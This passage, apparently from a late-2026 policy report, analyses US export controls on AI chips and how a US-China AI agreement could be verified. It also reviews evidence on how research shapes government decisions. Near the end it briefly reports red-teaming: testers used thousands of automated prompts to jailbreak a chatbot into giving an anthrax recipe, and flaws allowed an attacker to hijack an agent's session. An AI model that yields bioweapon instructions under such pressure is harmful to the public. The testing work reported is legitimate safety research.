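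BIS addressed renting itself on 16 November 2026, in a rule meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced AI on American chips, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule took effect three days later. Its main provisions, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), are these:

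- Data centres: a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to a company from China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips involved. An operator that already has the chips needs permission before it starts renting them out on this scale.
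- Five countries: anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence, because BIS thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from there.
- Exemptions: American companies can receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. The data-centre limit doesn't apply to chips that run only a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.
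- Existing customers: data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates that exempts deals among pre-approved companies.

The data-centre limit is low. At 15,800 TPP per H100, 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s, or about 330 B200s. TechCrunch calculated a similar figure of 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

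At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need nearly four months to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to train a respectable model but not a frontier one. It might rent just under the limit at several sites, but BIS counts linked data centres together, and training one large model across unlinked sites would be very difficult. Unlinked sites would be more useful for answering customers' questions.

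The rule has several weaknesses. It requires a licence but bans nothing, and BIS will decide each application on its merits. Someone also has to verify that a cluster is running only a recommender system. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) casts doubt on whether BIS has clear legal authority over rented computing power, since the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have granted it. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

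BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS itself, had written the rule. A specialist told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen that happen before. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, approved 880,000 chips for sale to China, so it may be reluctant to refuse licences for 760.

### How many chips China gets anyway

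There is no reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. ChinaTalk estimates that China added a million or more chips that year, so the middle estimate would be about a seventh of the total, though smuggled chips are probably more powerful than most of the others. The range of smuggling estimates is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving.

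Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He said the sales took place "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

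Renting chips may be a bigger gap in the controls. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard. The new rule could make the 2027 projection too high. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a November post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models on Blackwell chips. The claim remains unconfirmed, but it fits Graylin's account that Chinese developers mostly train their frontier models in data centres abroad.

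China's own output is harder to estimate. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That estimate is old, and Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls were working. If it was roughly right, the Commerce Department later approved more than four times as many American chips for China as Huawei could make in 2025. Business Standard reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. But other large Chinese developers still depend heavily on Nvidia's CUDA software.

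Chinese companies keep up by using Huawei's chips, buying smuggled ones and renting others abroad. The controls have still had some effect, since companies would not bother renting in Malaysia or buying from smugglers if they could easily get the same chips at home. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

### How far behind Chinese models are

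| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Which model's answers people prefer | The best American model's lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | Combined performance on many tests | Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025 |
| Developers' benchmark results | Set tasks, which developers can train for | Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several in July 2026 |
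| Anthropic's estimate | An American competitor's judgment | American systems were at least several months ahead in May 2026 |

These measures can't be averaged, because they capture different things. People who compare two short answers may not notice a difference that would be obvious over a day's work. Developers can also close a gap on benchmarks by training on a rival's outputs, without matching the rival's ability to invent new methods.

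Kimi K3 is the strongest example for people who think the controls have failed. According to Business Standard, it was a major step towards closing the gap between open-weight models and the leading American ones, and was much cheaper to use. But by the time Moonshot released it, Anthropic had already put out Fable 5, whose hacking abilities had worried the US government enough to take it off the market for weeks. And if DePue is right about the Blackwell chips, Kimi K3 shows that the controls leak and is weak evidence of what Moonshot could have done without American hardware.

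A large shortage of chips can produce a surprisingly short delay. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and that both countries also quadruple their training compute each year. (The second number is invented.) Each country's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the delay in years is:

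ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) / ln(12)

| Leader's advantage in compute | Follower's delay |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 months |
| 5 times | 7.8 months |
| 10 times | 11.1 months |

On these assumptions, halving China's training compute would add only a little over three months, about as long as one of the 90-day pauses Amodei has proposed. Removing the quarter that China may be renting would add six weeks. The real effect could be greater because companies seem to use the rented chips for their most important training. It could also be smaller if they can learn the leader's methods faster than they could discover them.

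The formula covers only how soon a country can train a model. A country with a fifth of the chips can also run only about a fifth as many AI agents, even if its model is just as good. The number of agents matters more as they take over more work, including AI research. The controls may therefore do more to limit how widely China can use advanced AI than to keep it from building a good model.

This evidence doesn't prove that the controls caused the gap. American companies also have more money, and they were ahead before October 2022. Without the controls, China might be three months behind, level, or still seven months behind.

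### Self-sufficiency, retaliation and talks

The oldest objection to the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Beijing already wanted to do so, and its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan included targets for domestic semiconductors. But the controls probably gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

The H200 decision partly tested Nvidia's argument that American sales discourage Chinese chipmaking. Washington offered the chips, but Beijing limited imports to protect its own manufacturers, so selling more now would do little to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Critics of the controls can reply that Beijing did this because it had learned from three years of restrictions not to depend on American supplies. They may well be right, but in that case lifting the controls would not repair the damage already done.

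Restrictions on chipmaking equipment weaken the objection that export controls push China to make its own chips. The controls do give China a motive to replace the chips it can't buy, and it would have the means if the United States withheld only chips. But without the best lithography machines, it struggles to make advanced chips in large numbers.

China's retaliation is easier to document. The day after the controls of December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met that October, both governments suspended these measures for a year, and BIS (2025) stayed its ownership rule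 until 9 November 2026. Tariffs were also part of the dispute, so chip policy was not the only cause. Still, the United States suspended one of its own restrictions to get China to suspend controls that US policy had helped provoke.

There is less evidence that controls harm talks about AI. In July 2026, China's government denounced the congressional chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Two months later, the US and China announced their hotline for AI incidents. Trump and Xi met cordially in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. The chip dispute remained unresolved, and one consultant thought the two sides might start with easier subjects, such as farm trade (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

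However, a friendly meeting does not amount to an agreement on AI. The controls may do the most harm to proposals such as Amodei's, which ask Beijing to accept limits on its AI while remaining cut off from the best chips.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer. American officials suspected it of helping to move restricted chips to China. Megaspeed has said it complies with US export rules, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

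Whatever investigators conclude about Megaspeed, the official response was slow:

1. Jensen Huang testified that he had learned of government investigations into the company sometime in 2024.
2. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list, after someone blocked some of its efforts to inspect shipments.
3. That November Huang said publicly that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, as Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* recounts.
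4. In late 2025 the Commerce Department handed its investigation to the Justice Department, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted its agents. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure.
5. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before the government restricted sales. During that time, another supplier could have sold to Megaspeed without the warning that a public listing gives. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator wants to see the letters the Commerce Department sent to Nvidia, which could show what the company knew. The Senate Banking Committee has called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify on 17 December.

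The case shows how much enforcement depends on sellers. Nvidia can inspect a customer's data centre as a condition of sale, while BIS has to work through foreign governments and long supply chains. But the seller's inspections are a poor safeguard if it makes more money by accepting what customers say without checking closely.

### The bills in the defence package

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). For the chip bills to become law, Congress still had to pass the whole package, as it has every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

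- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. In its original form, it also gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or some other way of keeping track of them, a technology that might also help to check an international agreement.
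- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Washington would first negotiate with allied governments, then impose the controls on foreign companies directly. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies could do this work with American permission.

The Overwatch Act would have little effect on current sales, because the administration already refuses to allow Blackwell chip sales to China. It would mainly stop a president from changing that policy after a phone call or a trade deal. The Match Act might matter more over several years, because the shortage of chipmaking tools is the hardest one for China to overcome.

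Chip tracking would have been most useful in a case like Megaspeed's. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly unworkable, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to use its own tracking software, which the US government could audit. Tracking can show that a chip has left Singapore, but not who is renting a chip that stayed there.

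### Which aim the evidence supports

The evidence best supports the claim that controls help the United States keep a lead of months, along with a larger advantage in the number of AI systems it can run. Chinese developers say they are short of chips and pay to use American ones abroad, and their models have mostly stayed behind. A lead of months is useful to a government that wants time for safety tests or defensive work, but it is much shorter than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive. It is also unclear how much of the lead would remain without the controls.

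The claim that export controls deny AI to China's military has much weaker support. Armed forces can run open-weight models on a few hundred chips, and smugglers have probably delivered many times that number. The US government also approved sales to companies that the Pentagon now lists as military. Controls can't stop China's armed forces from using AI, though they might prevent its use on a very large scale.

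In negotiations, the United States has so far used the controls to win relief from Chinese countermeasures, but no known limit on Chinese AI. The controls might still help in negotiating such limits, because China wants American restrictions lifted even while it limits its own purchases. To use them that way, a president would have to offer chips that Congress is now trying to stop him from selling.

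## Could rival states check an agreement on AI?

In 2026 the United States and China began official talks on the dangers of AI, though the United States has not yet traded chips for limits on Chinese AI. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, and in November they reportedly agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. None of this includes verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping its word. Without it, a government that held back would have to trust a rival that might gain a great deal by cheating.

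### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments both published accounts of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The American list of results is in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list is in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two governments describe the dialogue and the channel in almost identical words. They differ mostly on what to call the technology and what the talks might lead to.

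| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the US says both leaders agreed to use | AI |
| Dialogue | On risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | On risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with no definition of an incident | Agreed, with no definition of an incident |
| Military decisions (November) | People must be involved in major military action | AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of armed forces |
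| Wider aim | Diplomacy that does not drift toward "global governance" | Global governance with a central role for the United Nations |
| Checks | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording" on super intelligence. The disagreement over the wider aim is more serious. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, ruled out any "globalist scheme of control". That phrase could easily cover an international inspectorate.

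US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They held a first session in September. Tying AI to trade gives it the attention of two powerful officials, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December neither government seemed to have announced that the November round had taken place.

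It is also unclear what either side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Bessent has mentioned agents that nobody can control and terrorists who acquire the ability to make cyber or biological weapons. Even a clear duty to report would cover only what a government knew. Washington, for example, could not have warned Australia about the Medicare breach before OpenAI noticed it.

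The military understanding is even vaguer. On television the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first rule could cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an offensive.

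No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control but did not mention weapons. Xi and President Biden set a precedent in November 2024 by agreeing that people must make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the new understanding covers more operations, but asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or just the whole operation.

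Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be extremely difficult because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second. An officer would also still be "involved" if he or she approved each of a machine's recommendations within two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

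### Declaring and counting chips

An agreement about large training runs would be easier to check, because those runs need a lot of hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out how governments could do it. (Aaron Scher later worked on MIRI's draft treaty.) They assume that leaders want an agreement to work, but that a state with plenty of money and skill might still try to cheat. The job has four parts:

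1. Each country declares its data centres and AI chips.
2. Inspectors count the chips and make sure they stay where they are.
3. Inspectors confirm what the chips are doing.
4. Each side searches for chips and sites that the other has not declared.

Countries could exchange lists of their large AI sites almost immediately. These declarations would only be claims, but they would make cheating easier to prove. Once a government has promised that its list is complete, leaving a large AI site off it is a violation, whatever the site is used for.

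Inspectors could also start counting chips straight away if governments let them in. They would visit each site, compare the chips with the government's declaration and install cameras to catch anyone removing them. The main weakness is the first count, because a government that wanted a secret reserve could leave smuggled chips off its declaration.

Production records would help find some of the missing chips. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could add up the chips those factories had made and subtract those that owners had declared or destroyed. Scher and Thiergart expect this to work better than looking for secret data centres. But China would have to open Huawei's suppliers to foreign inspectors, and the records for chips already sold may be poor.

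Eventually, chips could report their own location. A trusted server would send the chip a message, the chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and the server would measure how long the reply took. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. The weakness is that someone could extract the key and put it in another device near the server, and that device could then reply in place of a chip on another continent.

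Nvidia's planned tracking software and the Chip Security Act might give governments some practice with this technology. The technology would need much stronger protection to work in a treaty, because a chip's owner might be a state with excellent engineers.

### Confirming what the chips are doing

Inspectors could check an agreement to switch chips off by counting the chips and using a camera and an electricity meter to confirm that the building is idle. Most proposals would let companies keep using their chips to serve customers, though, so inspectors would also need to tell this work apart from a forbidden training run on the same chips.

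One method resembles a financial audit. A data centre records every job its chips perform, and inspectors check enough of the records to show that the unchecked chip-hours are too few for a violation. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run would use about 8% of them.

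Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the declared jobs and see whether they got the same results. If 8% of the site's work was falsely declared and rerunning a job always exposed the lie, the chance of catching at least one false job would be:

1 − 0.92ⁿ

where n is the number of equal-sized jobs in the sample. With 36 jobs, the chance is about 95%. A large violation is therefore surprisingly easy to catch by sampling, provided that inspectors have the complete records and can rerun the jobs.

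Inspectors would have to rerun the sampled jobs somewhere that both governments trusted not to leak the code or data, and no such place exists. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". A much lower limit would also be harder to enforce. At MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, a forbidden run would use only 0.08% of the site's chip-hours, so inspectors would need to sample more than 3,700 jobs for the same 95% chance of catching it.

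Inspectors might instead restrict what the chips can do by limiting the speed of the links between groups of them. When many chips train a model together, the groups repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections each group has calculated for the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of corrections at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes. A link that carries one gigabit a second would take about 27 minutes to send it. A long training run might need 100,000 such exchanges, which would take about five years. The same link could easily carry the text of customers' questions and answers.

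Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think companies could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The weakness of this approach is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, by compressing the corrections that chips send each other or sending them less often.

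A more ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip. The processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips it communicates with. A sealed case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also warned that most of the methods they describe would need years of research before use.

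If inspectors can combine several kinds of evidence, no single device has to be perfect. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. A state that got around the chip features and monitoring devices would still need its engineers to keep quiet. But whistleblowers are least likely to come forward in the countries where they would face the worst punishment. Baker and colleagues also say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

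### Searching for hidden sites

How small a secret site do inspectors have to find? The time a training run takes is:

total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

At the same speed per chip as before, 30,000 chips would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days, while 1,000 chips would need about eight years.

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling can roughly double that. A site with 30,000 chips would use about 42 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes. A rival might notice the large power lines and cooling equipment it would need through national technical means (a state's own ways of observing others from outside, such as satellites and intercepted signals). A site with 1,000 chips would use 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Satellites would probably miss it, but it would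 be little use for a secret training run that needed 30,000 chips.

The danger is that small sites could work together. Eight sites with 1,000 chips each could finish the run in about a year if their owner solved the communication problem. Inspectors would have to notice 8,000 missing chips, which is less than 1% of a national stock of a million. The United States has more chips than China, so Chinese inspectors would need an even more accurate count. If the middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 is right, a Chinese government could equip all eight sites with about 6% of them.

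Better algorithms make the task harder every year. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling at the rate MIRI's drafters cite, threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations when governments sign an agreement would become much easier to train in secret:

| Years after signing | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
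| 0 | 10²⁶ | 7.9 years | 7,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years | 2,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 months | 880 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 months | 290 |

The building that satellites could safely ignore at first would be a serious threat after three years. The decline might be slower under an agreement, because a cheater could learn less from other countries' published research. Governments could also lower the limit each year, but the sampling example shows that a lower limit takes more work to check.

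A limit on initial training also misses what developers do afterwards. They increasingly improve a model by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding its successes. A company could stop its initial run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just within the limit, and then use as many again on this later training. The limit could count both stages, but later training would be harder to detect because it consists largely of the model producing answers, which looks much like serving customers. Slow connections between groups of chips would also hinder it less, because each group can do much of the work separately.

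Existing models are even harder to control. A thousand chips might need eight years to train a model, but they could run many copies of one that someone had already trained or stolen. Scher and Thiergart suggest guarding the weights so well that they can't leave a monitored data centre. The safeguards would have to be in place before any copies leaked, and they can't work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

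### Why inspection is hard to accept

Rival states rarely agree to limit weapons of any kind, even though they could save money by staying at the same relative strength with fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections intrusive enough to detect cheating also show a rival where the weapons are and how to defeat them. If inspectors see less, the agreement is too easy to break.

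They find this problem in the Cold War, great-power competition after the First World War, and Iraq's dispute with UN inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear inspectors even when he had little to hide, because what they learned could help the United States find and attack him.

An invented example shows how the trade-off can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose a state gains 60 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 40 if it is caught. It can expect to gain from cheating unless the chance of detection is at least 60%. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 30 to each state, so neither will accept inspections that expose secrets worth more than 30.

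| Type of inspection | Chance of detecting cheating | Value of the secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 0 |
| Visits to declared sites | 50% | 15 |
| Full access to code and staff | 80% | 45 |

Both states would be better off with an agreement, but no type of inspection makes one possible. Satellites and visits catch too few cheaters, and full access would harm the states more than the agreement would help them.

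This problem is probably especially bad for AI. An inspector who reads training code might learn how to build a better model, whereas counting the tanks in a depot teaches a foreign inspector little about how to build a better tank. The secrets belong to private companies as well as governments, and Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence even from an invited American evaluator's report. A state considering sabotage could also use a list of data centres to choose targets.

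### Chips that keep secrets

Engineers hope to avoid the trade-off by designing checks that reveal the answer to one question and nothing else. In the invented example, a device that detected 70% of cheating and exposed secrets worth only 20 would make an agreement possible.

American testers could, for example, evaluate a Chinese developer's model without getting the model or revealing their questions. Some Nvidia chips can already create a sealed area in which only approved code runs and outsiders can't read the data. The developer could load its model, the testers could load their questions, and both could approve the program that runs the test and releases only the score. The device could also check that the tested model was the same one the developer was selling.

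Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a determined state. Beijing might also suspect that Washington could read the data inside Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia is an American company. Chinese-made devices would raise the same suspicion in Washington. The two governments might have to design the hardware together, or let each other take apart random samples. Even a perfectly secure test could miss dangerous abilities, because nobody yet knows how to test reliably for many of them.

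Location checks could also protect secrets, since they might show that a chip is in a certain region without revealing its address. But these techniques protect information only about chips that a government has agreed to have checked, and they can't find undeclared chips that lack the device needed for the checks. To look for those, inspectors might have to enter buildings that a government says are military, and it could have good reasons to refuse even if it was complying with the agreement.

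So privacy-preserving checks may weaken Coe and Vaynman's objection for civilian data centres, but hardly at all for secret sites. The checks would still be useful, because a state that knew its rival's largest data centres were complying would have to worry only about a smaller and slower secret project.

### A treaty with inspectors and one without

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, is one of the best examples of strong verification. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, inspected each other's missiles and sites, sometimes at short notice, and watched each other destroy the missiles. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700.

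The Americans also kept inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one. The Americans could X-ray part of a missile container as it left, an early check that let them tell the two apart without dismantling the missile and protected most other secrets.

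Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Verification had helped both sides keep the agreement for years, but it could not force a government to stay in a treaty it no longer wanted.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It took effect in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped create the convention while secretly expanding its own weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths of 1979. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

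Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and companies' secrets at risk. These objections match the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe almost exactly.

Two treaties can't prove that inspections determine whether states comply. Gorbachev also wanted better relations and cuts in military spending, and missiles are much easier to count than bacteria. The comparison is still useful because AI resembles both. Today's largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could treat them somewhat like missiles. Research into better algorithms is more like biology, since a small team can do it in an ordinary building and the same work has peaceful uses. As algorithms improve, more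 of what governments want to limit will resemble biology rather than missiles.

The missile treaty was also simpler because it banned a whole class of weapon, so any such missile an inspector found after the deadline was a violation. If AI chips remain legal and only some uses are forbidden, finding a chip doesn't show that a state has broken the agreement.

### What could be checked, and when

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, because physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Their estimate depends on leaders who badly want an agreement, and in late 2026 neither Trump nor Xi had offered foreign inspectors access to anything. With that access, the possible agreements differ greatly:

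- Within months: the two countries could check lists of large data centres, count the chips inside, and confirm that agreed sites were idle or that nobody was building new ones. They could also test the incident channel with regular calls and joint exercises. Undeclared chips would remain the main gap.
- After years of work: they might verify a cap on training runs while the same data centres kept serving customers, or test each other's models without being able to copy them. They would need secure devices that both sides trusted, and the cap would have to cover work done after initial training.
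- Perhaps never: they might be unable to confirm that nobody was researching better algorithms, that no secret copy of a powerful model existed, or that an officer had really thought about a machine's recommendation before approving an attack.

A partial check could still be useful. If inspections limited a cheater to 8,000 hidden chips, a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about a year instead of three months, giving the other side more time to discover it. A government might accept a small chance of undetected cheating if the cheater would gain only a modest lead, but not if a single secret project could end in disaster.

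The slowest work could begin before any treaty. Engineers could build prototypes of secure devices and attack them to find weaknesses, and American verifiers working under a law like the FRONTIER Act could learn how to audit training records in the United States. Sharing test methods, which Bessent has proposed, would give Chinese and American specialists a reason to start working together. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree to a joint trial at one civilian data centre in each country without accepting any limit on AI.

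## Which efforts improve government decisions?

Even a joint trial at one data centre would need officials who can understand a training record and know whom to call if something in it looks wrong. Most governments have few such people. Researchers, civil servants and private funders can help the people who choose a country's AI strategy. Such help is useful only if leaders act differently when they know more. Experiments have tested whether they do, though in fields far from AI.

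### Does informing officials change policy?

The best-known test is *How Research Affects Policy* (Jonas Hjort and colleagues, 2021), which covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers first offered local officials the chance to buy the results of policy evaluations. Officials were willing to pay, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they learned the results. In a second experiment, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors that sending reminder letters is a cheap way to collect more tax. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

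That is a large effect for a short session. But a mayor can send letters without a parliament's consent, and the letters bring in money. A law on frontier AI has well-funded opponents, and nobody can show ministers results from a trial that compared countries with and without one.

Good evidence often isn't enough to get governments to change even simple policies. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues (2024) followed 73 trials that American cities had run on their own letters and messages to residents, and found that the cities later adopted only 27% of the tested changes. The strength of the result made little difference to whether a city adopted the change. Cities were much more likely to adopt a change to a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one.

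Officials also read evidence selectively. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023) ran experiments at development-bank workshops and found that policymakers responded more to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians figures about public and private services. The politicians often misread figures that contradicted their views, and giving them more evidence made this worse.

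An adviser on AI should therefore suggest a specific step that the official has the power to take, ideally within an existing process. It also helps to give advice before the subject becomes partisan, though it may already be too late for that in the United States.

### Testing models inside government

Britain has gone furthest in hiring its own testers. The AI Security Institute reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority use of public supercomputers and access to leading models before release. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

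The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how four of the lab's testers asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it supplied a list of materials and a recipe. The team reports its findings to the developer, who tries to fix the safeguards. The lab has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

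Government findings have most clearly changed decisions made by companies. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the institute's American counterpart had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

It is harder to find a government that changed its own mind. After the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, Britain's AI minister said, "We've taken action based on our findings," but City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* doesn't record what the action was. The institute's November letter to Andy Burnham is also weak evidence, because it may have strengthened a position he already held. In the letter, the institute warned that AI systems able to improve themselves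 without people had "come a lot closer in recent months", and Burnham quoted the letter's conclusions when he called for a G20 agreement. But the AI Security Institute (2026) sent it on 29 November, the day after Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as The Straits Times reports.

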